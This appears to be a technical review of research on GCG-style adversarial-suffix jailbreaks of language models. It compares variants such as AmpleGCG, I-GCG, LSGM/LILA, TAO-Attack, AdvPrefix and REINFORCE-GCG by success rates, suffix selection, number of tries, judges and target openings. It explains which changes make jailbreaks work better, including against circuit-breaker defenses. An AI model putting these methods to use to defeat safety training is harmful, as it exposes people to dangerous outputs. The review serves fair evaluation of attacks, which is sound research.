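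The 20% that AmpleGCG reports for default GCG is well below the 56% that Zou and colleagues reported for individual attacks on the same model. Stricter judging may explain some of the gap, but the baseline was weak even without considering the selection rule.

### Better selection and extra tries

Overgeneration uses the same search but changes what counts as success. The default attack tries one suffix per request, while augmented GCG tries every suffix it has saved. The default suffix is one of the sampled candidates, so trying all of them cannot lower the score.

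Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, explain how large this effect can be. If each try succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $K$ tries is

$$1-(1-p)^K.$$

An attack that works 1% of the time has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries and a 98% chance in 392. Chouldechova and colleagues apply this to a 2023 paper in which Huang and colleagues reported success rates of 89% for their own attack and 31% for GCG on Llama-2-13B-Chat. Huang and colleagues' attack drew 392 responses per request and kept the best, while GCG got a single response to its final suffix. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would also give GCG 392 tries, using suffixes from its intermediate steps.

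An invented example can separate the two effects. Suppose GCG attacks ten requests and saves 100 suffixes for each.

| What the attacker submits | Requests broken |
|---|---|
| The suffix with the lowest loss | 2 of 10 |
| One suffix chosen by a better rule | 4 of 10 |
| All 100 saved suffixes | 8 of 10 |

Trying every suffix raises the score by 60 points. Better selection accounts for 20 of those, since it still uses only one try per request, and the extra tries account for the other 40. If a new attack returns one suffix per request and breaks five requests, it leads default GCG by 30 points but GCG with the better selection rule by only 10. If the new attack breaks nine requests with 100 tries each, it should be compared with the version of GCG that tries every suffix and breaks eight.

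Liao and Sun report only the equivalents of the top and bottom rows. Their counts show that choosing a suffix by its loss works much better than chance, although they conclude that the loss is a poor basis for the choice. On Llama-2, the lowest-loss suffix worked 20% of the time. The average candidate from an individual run worked about 4% of the time if there were 256,000 candidates per request, as the settings imply, or about 5% if there were 192,000, the number listed in a later comparison. This comparison somewhat overstates how well the loss picks suffixes, because the average includes poor candidates from the early steps.

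The best evidence for the middle row comes from Xiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), who optimize universal suffixes in *Breadth Beats Depth* and choose among the final suffixes of several short runs. When they chose by average loss over the 20 training requests, the suffix broke Llama-2-7B-Chat on 55.0% of 200 HarmBench requests. When they used the same search procedure but a different selection rule, the figure was 78.7%. The second rule keeps the suffixes that bring the loss below a threshold on the most requests, then ranks them by a mix of the average loss and the loss on the harder half of the requests.

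Both versions submit one suffix, so this 24-point gain does not come from extra tries. The better rule also uses only losses, which suggests that averaging them across requests causes much of the problem for universal suffixes. A suffix with very low loss on easy requests can have a good average and still fail on the hard ones.

In the 2023 paper, trying more suffixes per request raised the success rate. Zou and colleagues tested several transferred suffixes on GPT-4. The best single suffix worked on 34.5% of requests, and at least one of four suffixes worked on 46.9%.

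### When extra tries are a fair part of the attack

In an individual attack on an open model, extra tries are a realistic advantage because the attacker can test suffixes privately until one works. With a prompt and a response of 100 tokens each, testing one suffix from each of the 500 steps adds only about 0.4% to the compute of a default run. Testing all 256,000 candidates would roughly triple the compute.

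Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, note that generating the single response in a standard GCG evaluation takes less than 0.01% of the attack's compute. They stored the suffix from every step, sampled responses to each one, and compared different ways of dividing a fixed number of FLOPs between optimization and sampling. Across the attacks they tested, shifting compute from optimization to sampling raised success rates by up to 37 points without increasing the total compute.

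The 83.33% on Llama-2 is the success rate of the whole saved collection of suffixes. Different requests may need different suffixes from it, so the attack is not universal in the sense of one suffix that works on most requests. In a transfer attack on a closed model, the attacker has to send each try to the provider, which may notice hundreds of failed attempts.

Testing more candidates also gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly accepts one failed response in 1,000, then 1,000 independent tries would produce at least one false success on about 63% of requests. Candidates from the same step differ by only one or two tokens, so their errors are far from independent, but an accurate judge still matters more as the number of tries grows.

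### AmpleGCG's margin over GCG

AmpleGCG is a language model that generates suffixes. Liao and Sun trained it on up to 200 successful suffixes for each of the 318 requests on which augmented GCG had succeeded. Given a new request, it produces 200 suffixes in about four seconds. At least one of the 200 worked against Llama-2 for 99% of 100 test requests. Default GCG succeeded on 1% of the same requests in the individual setting and 39% in the multiple-request setting.

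The choice of requests explains part of AmpleGCG's 98-point lead over individual GCG. Liao and Sun picked 56 of the 100 requests because augmented GCG had failed on them in the individual setting, which meant the default attack had failed on them too. The number of tries explains much of the rest. When GCG could use all 257 suffixes saved from its multiple-request run, it scored 94%, while AmpleGCG scored 99% with the same number. AmpleGCG's lead over default GCG falls from 60 points to five in this comparison. The gap may be about ten points, because a breakdown in the paper shows GCG succeeding on 45 of the 56 hard requests, which would limit its total to 89%.

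AmpleGCG succeeded on all 56 hard requests when it had 1,000 tries, so working suffixes existed for them that the individual GCG runs had not found. The generator's speed is an advantage for anyone with many requests to test, but the reported six minutes for 100 requests leaves out the time needed to collect its training data. Liao and Sun list 122 hours for individual GCG on 100 requests, and at that rate the 445 requests used to collect the data would have taken about 540 hours.

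### What AmpleGCG-Plus added

In *AmpleGCG-Plus*, Kumar, Liao and colleagues (2024) trained a new generator on about 5 million successful suffixes instead of 58,000. They had noticed that Beaver-Cost often accepted harmless responses that contained no refusal, so they filtered the training data with the stricter HarmBench classifier. This removed 24% of the supposedly successful suffixes from augmented GCG. However, each of the 318 requests kept at least one successful suffix, so the errors had inflated the number of successful suffixes much more than the number of requests for which the attack worked.

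For the main results on Llama-2, Kumar and colleagues required Beaver-Cost and the HarmBench classifier to agree. They also gave the old and new generators the same number of tries.

| Tries per request | AmpleGCG, Beaver-Cost only (%) | AmpleGCG, both judges (%) | AmpleGCG-Plus, both judges (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 93 | 81 | 90 |
| 200 | 99 | 90 | 95 |
| 400 | 99 | 93 | 97 |

At 100 tries, the stricter judging lowers AmpleGCG's score by 12 points, more than the 9-point gap between it and its successor. These comparisons between generators are fair in both judging and number of tries.

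Their comparison with GCG is less even because it sets a single GCG suffix against 200 tries for AmpleGCG-Plus. For GPT-3.5, Kumar and colleagues report 96% for AmpleGCG-Plus and 12% for GCG, a score they copied from the earlier paper. They warn that the 12% may be too high because it relied on Beaver-Cost. Their table omits the 56% that Liao and Sun had reported for GCG on the same model with 140 saved suffixes.

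### One suffix or several in recent baselines

The finding has not changed how researchers usually run GCG as a baseline. In the main comparison by Xiao and colleagues, the GCG baseline ends with one suffix. Beyer and colleagues first sample one response at the end of the GCG run, as in the original evaluation, and then test other ways to sample. *Faster-GCG* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024), whose current version includes models released in 2026, also describes GCG as a search that produces one suffix.

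*The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) describes GCG as running until it reaches a limit or the model shows the targeted behavior. If the program checks the model's response after every step, it can try many suffixes but return only one. The run succeeds if the suffix from any step works, so its score is the same as if the experimenters had saved and tried every step's suffix.

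*REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) modifies GCG so that, once the model's most probable response is harmful, the search accepts a new suffix only if the most probable response is still harmful. This prevents the search from replacing a working suffix with one that lowers the loss but restores the refusal. Standard GCG lacks this rule, so a comparison between the two should test whether adding it also improves the baseline.

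## I-GCG and other changes to the search made at the original settings

Some researchers have kept GCG's 500 steps and 20-token suffix but changed how the search moves from one suffix to the next. If such a method beats GCG in the same number of steps, the default search did not make the best use of those steps. However, most of these papers also use a smaller batch than the original 512.

### The three parts of I-GCG

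*Improved Techniques for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (Jia, Pang and colleagues, 2025) introduces I-GCG, which combines three changes to GCG.

1. The target response changes. I-GCG adds a statement in which the model admits that its output is harmful, which should make it less likely to agree and then decline.
2. The search can replace several tokens in one step. It ranks the single-token candidates by loss, takes the best seven and merges them one after another, so that the merged candidates contain the best change, the best two changes, and so on. It then continues from the merged candidate with the lowest loss.
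3. The search starts from a suffix that has already worked. I-GCG first spends up to 1,000 steps on one easy request. It then uses the resulting suffix as the starting point for every other request, with up to 500 steps each. Ordinary GCG starts from a row of identical punctuation marks.

Merging adds seven evaluations to a batch of 256, and the measured time per step rises from 5.41 to 5.50 seconds. The top-k and suffix length match the 2023 settings, but the batch is half the original size.

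Jia and colleagues tested I-GCG on 50 AdvBench requests. A response counted as a success if it contained no refusal phrase from a list, ChatGPT-3.5 classified it as a success, and a person confirmed that classification. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, I-GCG succeeded on 100% of requests and GCG on 54%. On Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, GCG already succeeded on 98% and 92%, which left little room for improvement.

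### What each part contributes

Jia and colleagues added each part of I-GCG to GCG separately on Llama-2-7B-Chat. Two other experiments in the paper each leave out one part, and so test two more combinations.

| Changed target | Several tokens per step | Earlier suffix as start | ASR (%) | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 54 | 510 |
| Yes | No | No | 82 | 955 |
| No | Yes | No | 72 | 418 |
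| No | No | Yes | 68 | 180 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 82 | – |
| No | Yes | Yes | 92 | – |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 100 | 55 |

On their own, the three changes add 28, 18 and 14 points to GCG's success rate. These gains sum to 60 points, but the full method beats GCG by only 46, so the changes partly fix the same failures. How much each change adds depends on which others are already in place. Replacing several tokens per step adds nothing once the target has changed, but it adds 24 points to a search that starts from an earlier suffix. The new target adds 28 points to plain GCG but only 8 to a search with the other two changes.

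Together, the two changes to the search raise GCG's attack success rate from 54% to 92% with its original target. With 50 requests per row, the standard error of the difference between two rows is about 9 or 10 points if the rows are independent, so the smaller gains are individually uncertain.

Jia and colleagues repeated that comparison at four values of top-k, and the results further support replacing several tokens. With shortlists of 64, 128, 256 and 512 tokens, GCG scored 42%, 50%, 54% and 46%, while the new update scored 68%, 74%, 72% and 70%, a lead of at least 18 points each time. The sweep also tuned GCG slightly, and the default of 256 was best for it. They did not extend the sweep to GCG's batch size or suffix length. They chose the number of merged candidates by watching the loss on one request to Llama-2, the model used in the ablation.

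GCG had enough time in this experiment. Its average of 510 steps shows that some runs went past 500, and Jia and colleagues give a limit of 1,000 steps in their timing comparison. The times per step suggest that GCG also used batches of 256, so a full run would have tested 256,000 candidates, as many as a default run. GCG took 38.3 hours on the 50 requests, and I-GCG took 4.2 hours.

However, GCG was run only once per request. If all 23 failed runs continued to 1,000 steps, the 27 successful runs averaged only 93 steps. Most of the 38 hours would then have gone to searches that had stopped making progress, and the same compute could have been used to restart each of them several times. Jia and colleagues did not test restarts.

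### Whether the earlier suffix is a hidden budget

The 1,000 steps spent on the first request do not count towards the 500-step limit for the others. Spread over 50 requests, they would add 20 steps each and raise I-GCG's average from 55 steps to 75, which is too little extra compute to matter.

The earlier suffix is more important for the information it carries. Each new search starts from a suffix that has already overcome the same model's refusal of another request, whereas GCG has to find one from scratch. Zou and colleagues had already shown with their universal suffix how well a suffix can transfer between requests on Llama-2.

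GCG scored 68% when it also started from an earlier suffix, which reduces I-GCG's lead from 46 points to 32. The 68% may understate how much the better start helps GCG, because the 16 failed runs probably stopped at 500 steps, as in the main experiment. If they had all lasted 1,000 steps, they alone would have brought the average to 320 steps, but the reported average is 180. Some may instead have ended early with a response that the later checks rejected. On the other hand, Jia and colleagues describe using I-GCG itself to produce the starting suffix. If they did so here, GCG also benefited indirectly from the new target and update.

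The choice of first request affects speed more than success rate. Jia and colleagues chose an easy one from the fraud category, where GCG's loss fell quickly. Starting from a suffix for a random or a hard request also gave a 100% success rate, with averages of 78 and 112 steps respectively.

In *TAO-Attack*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran I-GCG without the earlier suffix and allowed up to 1,000 steps per request. It scored 68% on Llama-2, compared with 82% in Jia and colleagues' own test without the suffix. Different judges may explain some of the gap, since Xu and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo instead of ChatGPT-3.5. Both scores are well below the headline result of 100%, which therefore depends heavily on the starting suffix. Reusing a suffix makes sense for an attacker with many requests for one model, but a comparison of two search rules should start both from the same suffix.

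### LSGM and LILA: correcting the gradient

GCG tests many candidates to make up for its rough gradient. In *Improved Generation of Adversarial Examples Against Safety-aligned LLMs* (2024), Li, Guo and colleagues try to improve the gradient itself. They borrow from attacks on image classifiers whose weights are secret, where the attacker computes gradients on a substitute model and adjusts them so that they also work on the real one.

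The first adjustment, LSGM, uses the structure of a transformer. Each block takes a representation $z_m$, passes it through a module $R_m$ (attention or a feed-forward network) and adds the result to the original, so $z_{m+1} = z_m + R_m(z_m)$. The gradient flows back along both routes. LSGM multiplies the part that comes through the module by a factor $\gamma$, which Li and colleagues set to 0.5:

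$$\nabla_{z_m}\mathcal{L} = \nabla_{z_{m+1}}\mathcal{L} + \gamma\,\nabla_{z_m}R_m(z_m)\,\nabla_{z_{m+1}}\mathcal{L}.$$

On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the two parts of the gradient pointed in conflicting directions in most blocks. Li and colleagues changed random tokens and found that the effect on the loss travelled mainly along the direct route, which bypasses the module. When they weakened the gradient from that route instead, the success rate fell to zero.

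The second adjustment, LILA, acts at one token position in the model's middle layer. It replaces the gradient there with the difference between the representation at the start of the run and the current one, rescaled to the gradient's length. This biases the search toward moving the representation further in the direction it has taken so far. Both adjustments affect only the shortlist and add almost nothing to the time per step.

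Li and colleagues ran every method for 500 steps with a 20-token suffix on 100 AdvBench requests. They recorded how often the model produced the exact target response and how often the HarmBench judge classified the answer as a successful attack.

| Model | Search | Batch size | Exact target (%) | ASR (%) | Minutes per suffix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | GCG | 512 | 60 | 44 | 85 |
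| | GCG | 20 | 54 | 38 | 3 |
| | LSGM and LILA | 20 | 87 | 68 | 3 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | GCG | 512 | 58 | 40 | 170 |
| | GCG | 20 | 37 | 33 | 6 |
| | LSGM and LILA | 20 | 62 | 52 | 6 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | GCG | 512 | 95 | 92 | 85 |
| | GCG | 20 | 73 | 74 | 3 |
| | LSGM and LILA | 20 | 94 | 93 | 3 |
| Phi-3-Mini | GCG | 512 | 70 | 61 | 50 |
| | GCG | 160 | 60 | 59 | 17 |
| | LSGM and LILA | 160 | 81 | 68 | 17 |

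The paper's abstract reports exact target matches of 87% for its method and 54% for GCG, and attack success rates of 68% and 38%. These GCG scores come from runs with 20 candidates per step and a top-k of 4. By the formula used earlier, such a run takes $500 \times (2 \times 20 + 6) = 23{,}000$ units of compute, or 4.5% of a default run.

On Llama-2-7B, the new method keeps most of its margin when compared with GCG at its real defaults. It leads by 27 points on exact targets and 24 on attack success, and takes about a twenty-eighth of the time. The lead on exact targets does not depend on a judge. On Mistral, the 19-point lead in attack success shrinks to one point, so the gain there is almost entirely in speed.

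The small-batch comparison runs GCG for the same time as the new method, but with settings that were not chosen for GCG. A shortlist of four tokens suits a search with a more accurate gradient, and Li and colleagues argue that better gradients make small batches workable. They report one run per request and no restarts of individual attacks. They tested several values of $\gamma$ on Llama-2 and AdvBench, and those from 0.3 to 0.9 all improved on GCG, so the gain does not depend on one particular value.

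Li and colleagues did rerun GCG for universal suffixes, optimizing on 10 AdvBench requests and testing on the other 510. They repeated each attack ten times on Llama-2-7B, again with 20 candidates per step. GCG averaged 26.68%, with individual runs between 0.40% and 55.80%. LSGM and LILA together averaged 60.32%, with runs between 35.22% and 86.86%. The best runs differed by 31 points, close to the 34-point gap between the averages, so restarts would not have erased GCG's disadvantage in this test. But there is no corresponding result for a batch of 512 candidates, and on HarmBench requests the averages differed by only 12 points.

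### Momentum

Zhang and Wei (2024), in *Boosting Jailbreak Attack with Momentum*, make a smaller change, which they call MAC. GCG computes a new gradient at every step and discards the old one. MAC keeps a running average,

$$g \leftarrow \mu g + (1-\mu)\,g_t,$$

where $g_t$ is the new gradient and $\mu$ controls how much of the past remains. With $\mu = 0$ the method is GCG. The average should smooth out gradients that vary from step to step or, in a universal attack, from request to request.

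Zhang and Wei's own experiments stop after 20 steps with a batch of 256, so they measure early progress at about 2% of the default compute. Over five seeds on Vicuna-7B, the success rate of individual attacks rose from 75.0% to 76.0–76.6% for three values of $\mu$ and fell to 72.4% for the highest. The success rate of universal attacks rose from 38.1% to 48.6% at the best value. The standard error of this 10-point gain is nearly 8 points because the five runs varied widely, and Zhang and Wei chose the best of four values of $\mu$ using the test results. GCG had the same steps, batch size and number of runs, but no comparable setting to adjust.

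In Jia and colleagues' comparison on Llama-2-7B-Chat, MAC scored 56% and GCG 54%. That is a difference of one request out of 50.

### TAO-Attack

TAO-Attack closely follows the design of I-GCG. Xu and colleagues use a batch of 256 and spend 1,000 steps on a first suffix, then 500 on each remaining request. They change the loss and how the search ranks tokens.

GCG ranks a replacement token by the fall in loss that the gradient predicts. If $\Delta$ is the distance and direction from the current token's embedding (its vector inside the model) to the new one, the predicted fall is

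$$-g^\top \Delta = \lVert g\rVert\,\lVert\Delta\rVert\cos\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $\Delta$ and the direction in which the loss falls fastest. A distant token can rank highly even if it lies in a poor direction, and the gradient is least reliable over long distances. TAO-Attack first shortlists the 256 tokens with the best angle, then samples from them with a preference for a larger predicted fall.

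The new loss lowers the probability of a refusal after the target response. Once the model writes the whole target, the loss instead penalizes any harmless text that follows.

In Xu and colleagues' main comparison on Llama-2-7B-Chat, I-GCG and TAO-Attack both score 100% and GCG scores 54%. They say they ran each baseline with its recommended settings. Yet all 23 scores for older attacks that they do not mark as copied are identical to those in Jia and colleagues' paper, even though the judge had changed. Separate runs of a random search would hardly ever match so exactly, so Xu and colleagues probably reused the scores. If so, GCG received no new tuning or restarts, and its 54% is not a second measurement.

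The comparison of TAO-Attack and I-GCG from a fixed start is more informative. With up to 1,000 steps, TAO-Attack scored 92% on Llama-2 in an average of 305 steps, and I-GCG scored 68% in 604. Each TAO-Attack step takes 7% to 25% longer, but the attack still needed only a little over half as much time as I-GCG.

An ablation on Llama-2 shows that little of the gain comes from the new ranking. GCG with I-GCG's changed target scored 55%, and the new ranking raised this to 65%. Replacing that target with the loss that suppresses refusals raised it to 100%. Every score in the ablation is a multiple of five points, which suggests a sample of about 20 requests. If so, the new ranking succeeded on only two more requests, too few to be firm evidence, although it also reduced the average number of steps from 702 to 620. To test whether random sampling was responsible, Xu and colleagues gave GCG the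 same kind of sampling, and its score stayed at 55%.

The same experiments cast some doubt on how well I-GCG's parts work in other attacks. GCG with the changed target scored 82% in Jia and colleagues' tests but 55% in these experiments. Adding that target to TAO-Attack lowered its score from 100% to 65%, and adding multi-token updates lowered it to 85%.

### How much tuning could have recovered

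GCG clearly had room to improve at 500 steps. On Llama-2-7B, LSGM and LILA produced the exact target response far more often than default GCG, with less compute, and the multi-token update performed best at every top-k tested. These gains came from searching the same space of suffixes differently.

None of the four papers tuned GCG's batch size, starting suffix and restarts together, so the gap between their methods and a well-tuned GCG is unknown. It is probably smaller than the reported gap, since starting from an earlier suffix alone added 14 points to GCG's score in Jia and colleagues' tests. In Li and colleagues' runs on Llama-2-7B, reducing the batch from 512 to 20 lowered GCG's attack success by only six points, which shows that the default settings use compute inefficiently on that model. With the compute of one default run, an attacker could run the smaller search more than 20 times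 or extend it to about 11,000 steps.

The ranking can also change when other researchers run the methods. Xiao and colleagues gave GCG and I-GCG the same 500 steps, 20 tokens and batch of 128 in a universal attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat. Over three seeds, GCG averaged 43.7% and I-GCG 29.8%. On seven other models, the transferred suffixes averaged 52.5% for GCG and 52.7% for I-GCG. Their prompt tells the model how to begin its response, which is unusual and may suit one target better than the other. The result therefore does not overturn I-GCG's lead on individual requests, but it shows that the lead can depend on how the methods are tested.

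Tuning would not necessarily favor GCG, because the newer methods also have settings to tune. In *Claudini*, tuning substantially lowered the loss of a variant of LSGM.

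## Changing the response that GCG aims for

A jailbreak search has an objective, the quantity to minimize, and an optimizer, the procedure for finding a suffix that minimizes it. In default GCG, the objective is the loss on a fixed response opening, usually "Sure, here is" followed by a restatement of the request. Momentum and LSGM change only the optimizer. I-GCG also changes the objective by adding a statement to the opening. Other researchers have changed the objective much more while barely changing the optimizer, and their gains are as large as those from new optimizers.

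### Why a longer search may not help

Let $t$ be the target opening and $p(t)$ the probability that the model begins with it. The chance of a harmful response is

$$P(\text{harmful}) = p(t)\,P(\text{harmful}\mid t) + (1-p(t))\,P(\text{harmful}\mid \text{another opening}).$$

GCG optimizes only $p(t)$, the probability that the response begins with $t$. If the model goes on to help in 20% of the responses that begin with $t$, a suffix that makes $t$ certain succeeds 20% of the time. Some suffixes may also raise that percentage, but the loss does not favor them.

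Zhu, Amos and colleagues (2024), in *AdvPrefix*, call such an objective misspecified. They hand-labeled 800 responses to GCG attacks on four models. At lower losses, fewer responses were direct refusals, but more stopped after the opening or drifted away from the request, for example into a joke. Over 80% of the attacks with the lowest losses still failed. Zhu and colleagues then wrote the target opening into the model's response themselves (prefilling) and let the model continue. Prefilling reduces the loss to zero, as a perfect search would. It eliminated direct refusals but did not raise the success rate much.

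A fixed opening can also be hard to produce. Llama-3 usually begins with "Here", not "Sure". A suffix that makes it comply in its usual wording is all an attacker needs, but that suffix may still have a high loss. GCG therefore has to find a suffix that both overcomes the refusal and produces an unusual wording, and fewer suffixes do both. When Zhu and colleagues shortened the opening to "Here is" and reran GCG on Llama-3, the final losses fell, while success rates stayed the same or rose slightly.

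Running GCG for more steps can eventually make the model likely to begin with an opening it rarely writes, but it does little to help when the model writes the opening and then fails to answer.

### Choosing an opening for each model

AdvPrefix selects a target opening for each combination of model and request. The candidates are the beginnings of answers to the request written by models without safety training. The attacked model completes each candidate 25 times, and a judge measures the share of completions that are harmful. A candidate's score is its log-probability before any optimization plus 20 times the logarithm of this share. AdvPrefix picks the candidate with the highest score, or the top four. With four openings, the loss is the negative logarithm of their summed probability, so a suffix can succeed by making any one of them likely.

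After that, the attack is ordinary GCG. Zhu and colleagues ran it for 1,000 steps with 512 candidates per step on 50 AdvBench requests, and averaged four runs. They used Llama-3.1-70B as the judge and instructed it to reject answers that were incomplete or did not seriously address the request. The table gives their results in percent for a 20-token suffix and a single selected opening.

| Model | Target opening | Success | Direct refusal | Incomplete or off the request |
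|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Original | 13.0 | 72.3 | 14.6 |
| | Selected | 24.0 | 70.0 | 6.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | Original | 12.8 | 45.6 | 41.6 |
| | Selected | 54.6 | 23.7 | 21.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Original | 16.8 | 48.3 | 34.9 |
| | Selected | 45.0 | 18.0 | 37.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Original | 11.2 | 4.0 | 84.8 |
| | Selected | 42.0 | 17.0 | 41.0 |

The four models have similar success rates with the original opening, but for different reasons. Llama-2 mostly refuses outright, and the selected openings hardly change that, so GCG may need a better search for that model. Gemma-2 seldom refuses outright, which suggests that GCG's search already works well on it and the target is the problem. A stronger search helps on Gemma-2 only after the target has changed. Doubling the suffix to 40 tokens lowered the success rate slightly with the original opening, from 11.2% to 9.5%, but raised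 it from 42% to 51% with the selected one.

The paper's abstract reports a larger gain on Llama-3, from 14% to 80%. In that experiment, GCG optimized a whole 40-token prompt instead of adding a suffix to the request, so the rise from 12.8% to 54.6% is closer to how GCG is usually compared.

The same judge helped choose the openings and scored the final attacks, which could favor AdvPrefix, but the gain does not depend on that judge. In the whole-prompt experiment, the success rate on Llama-3 under the HarmBench judge was 27.8% with the original opening and 82.2% with the selected one. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* also tested AdvPrefix openings on Llama-3, using GCG's default settings, 200 HarmBench requests and the HarmBench judge. GCG's success rate was 35% with the benchmark's own target openings and 70% with those from AdvPrefix.

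Selecting the openings took about five minutes per request on two H100 GPUs in that test. A GCG step took 1.3 seconds on one H100, so a 500-step run takes about 11 minutes. Selection uses about as much GPU time as a second GCG run. If single runs succeed 35% of the time on average, two independent runs per request should succeed on at most $1-0.65^2 = 58\%$ of requests. Using the extra time for a restart would probably not have closed the gap.

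### Telling the model how to begin

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding not Forcing*, also argue that GCG's objective makes unnecessary demands, and they remove two of them.

Yang and colleagues call one of GCG's constraints the response pattern constraint. GCG tries to make the model begin its response with particular target words, but the prompt doesn't mention them, and a jailbroken model might naturally begin differently. Yang and colleagues measure the constraint as the loss on the target minus the loss on the response that the jailbroken model actually gives. To remove it, they add an instruction to the prompt that tells the model which words to begin with, so that the target becomes the natural way to comply.

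The other is the token tail constraint. GCG's loss covers every token of the target, including late ones whose exact form does not matter to the attacker. For example, Llama-3 tends to put a blank line and bold type before the first step of a list, while Llama-2 uses a plain line break. A suffix can therefore have a high loss merely because the model formats its answer differently from the target. To avoid this, Yang and colleagues compute the loss on only the first two tokens of the target.

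They optimized one string on 20 HarmBench requests, tested it on the standard set of 200, and repeated each experiment three times. The HarmBench classifier judged the responses. The table gives the average success rate in percent and the standard deviation over the three runs, on the model used for the search.

| Instruction on how to begin | Tokens in the loss | Llama-3-8B | Llama-2-7B-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
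| No | Whole target | 31.5 ± 27.6 | 50.8 ± 14.7 |
| No | First tokens only | 25.8 ± 19.6 | 20.7 ± 7.6 |
| Yes | Whole target | 51.0 ± 25.3 | 81.7 ± 1.2 |
| Yes | First tokens only | 85.2 ± 0.3 | 77.8 ± 1.5 |

The instruction helps on both models, but shortening the loss helps only on Llama-3 and only when combined with the instruction. Without the instruction, shortening the loss reduces the success rate on Llama-2 by 30 points, probably because targeting two tokens is not enough to make the model continue with an answer it has not been told to give. The gain from the shorter loss on Llama-3 is uncertain because the paper reports two success rates for the instruction with the full loss, 51.0% in the table and 71.8% in the text. The higher rate would reduce the gain from 34 points to 13.

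GCG and the new method used the same search settings: 500 steps, a batch size of 128, a top-k of 256, a 100-token string and the same training requests. The batch is a quarter of GCG's original size and the string is five times as long, so the 31.5% is not a default GCG score. Yang and colleagues had also already replaced "Sure, here is" with "Here is" in their baseline on Llama-3.

Even with these settings matched, the two attacks differed in more than the loss. The new method puts the optimized string before the request, while GCG puts it after. Yang and colleagues moved it because two tokens were enough for optimizing a prefix but not a suffix. The added instruction may also weaken refusals on its own, and the main comparison has no run with the instruction but no optimized string. The 54-point gain on Llama-3 therefore comes from a new prompt layout as well as a new loss.

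Chance probably does not explain the gain, even though GCG's three results varied widely. They averaged 31.5% with a standard deviation of 27.6 points, so the best of them was at most about 71%, still below the new method's 85.2%. The new strings also transferred better, raising average success on seven other models from 18.4% to 50.3%.

### Rewarding harmful responses

REINFORCE-GCG largely gives up the fixed target. At each step, the attacked model generates responses, and a judge gives each a reward between 0 and 1 for harmfulness. The search then tries to make the more harmful responses more probable and the less harmful ones less probable. For $K$ responses $y_i$ with rewards $r_i$, the basic loss is

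$$\mathcal{L}(x) = -\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left(r_i-\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq i}r_j\right)\log p(y_i\mid x).$$

The term in brackets compares a response's reward with the average reward of the others. It is positive when the response is more harmful than average, so making that response more probable lowers the loss. A small constant lets the search continue when all the rewards are equal.

The method uses up to four responses: the usual target opening with a continuation, a random sample, the greedy response (the one the model gives when it always picks the most probable token), and the most likely harmful response found so far. The target opening gives the search a direction before the model has produced anything harmful. On Llama-3-8B, adding only the random sample left the success rate at about 35%. Adding the earlier harmful response raised it to 56%, and adding the greedy response raised it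 to 73%.

*REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* compares REINFORCE-GCG with GCG on 200 HarmBench requests, running each attack once per request with GCG's default settings. The success rate rose from 35% with GCG to 73% with REINFORCE-GCG on Llama-3-8B, from 32% to 56% on Llama-2-7B, from 57% to 88% and from 63% to 87% on two sizes of Gemma 1.1, and from 86% to 95% on Vicuna-7B. REINFORCE-GCG also protects a suffix that already works and returns the best suffix instead of the last one, so the gains may not come from the loss alone.

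The HarmBench judge that supplies the rewards also decides whether the attack succeeded. The attack can therefore exploit the judge's mistakes, whereas default GCG doesn't use the judge in its search. A related experiment used separate judges for the search and the evaluation. It applied the same objective to projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that optimizes continuous values and converts them to tokens. On Gemma 1.1 2B, the search judge accepted 96% of the responses at 128 tokens, but the evaluation judge accepted only 70%. With the fixed target, the rates were closer, at 66% and 58%. Some of the apparent gain therefore came from fitting the search judge. But the evaluation judge's acceptance rate still rose by 12 percentage points, and by 26 for responses of up to 512 tokens.

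The reward also makes each step slower. On Llama-3, a step takes 2.6 seconds when the responses are short and harmless and 13.2 seconds when they are long and harmful, compared with 1.3 seconds for GCG. A 500-step run therefore takes between 22 and 110 minutes instead of 11. To account for this, the paper includes a comparison in which GCG runs for 5,000 steps on a sample of 50 requests. REINFORCE-GCG still did better on Llama-3 at most running times. This is a useful control for a longer search, but it does not test GCG with several fresh starts.

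The paper also tested each kind of target opening with each kind of loss, on Llama-3 and on a version defended by circuit breakers, a form of training that disrupts the model's internal representations when it starts to produce harmful text. The scores are success rates in percent.

| Target opening | Loss | Llama-3-8B | With circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Fixed target | 35 | 2 |
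| AdvPrefix | Fixed target | 70 | 14 |
| HarmBench | Judge's reward | 73 | 23 |
| AdvPrefix | Judge's reward | 81 | 48 |

On the undefended model, a better opening does almost as well as the reward. The 3-point difference between them is smaller than its standard error of about 4.5 points, and GCG's steps are faster with a new opening than with the reward. Adding the reward raises the success rate by 38 points with the HarmBench opening but by only 11 with the AdvPrefix one. On the defended model, the reward matters more, and the two changes work best together. Default GCG succeeds on 2% of requests there, which would make the defense look nearly unbreakable, but the same number of steps with another objective breaks it on about half of them.

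### Separating the objective from the optimizer

These results show that a low GCG score can be due to the objective instead of the optimizer. On Llama-3, GCG scores 35% with its default objective and 70% with AdvPrefix openings. If a new attack also used those openings and scored 70%, its search might have contributed nothing to the gain over default GCG.

An attack with a better objective can beat default GCG even if its search is worse. In one REINFORCE experiment on Llama-3, the attack proposed random token changes instead of gradient-guided ones, chose among them with the new objective, and beat default GCG by a large margin. Random changes were less effective than gradient-guided ones whenever both used the same objective, so the advantage came from how the attack scored the candidates.

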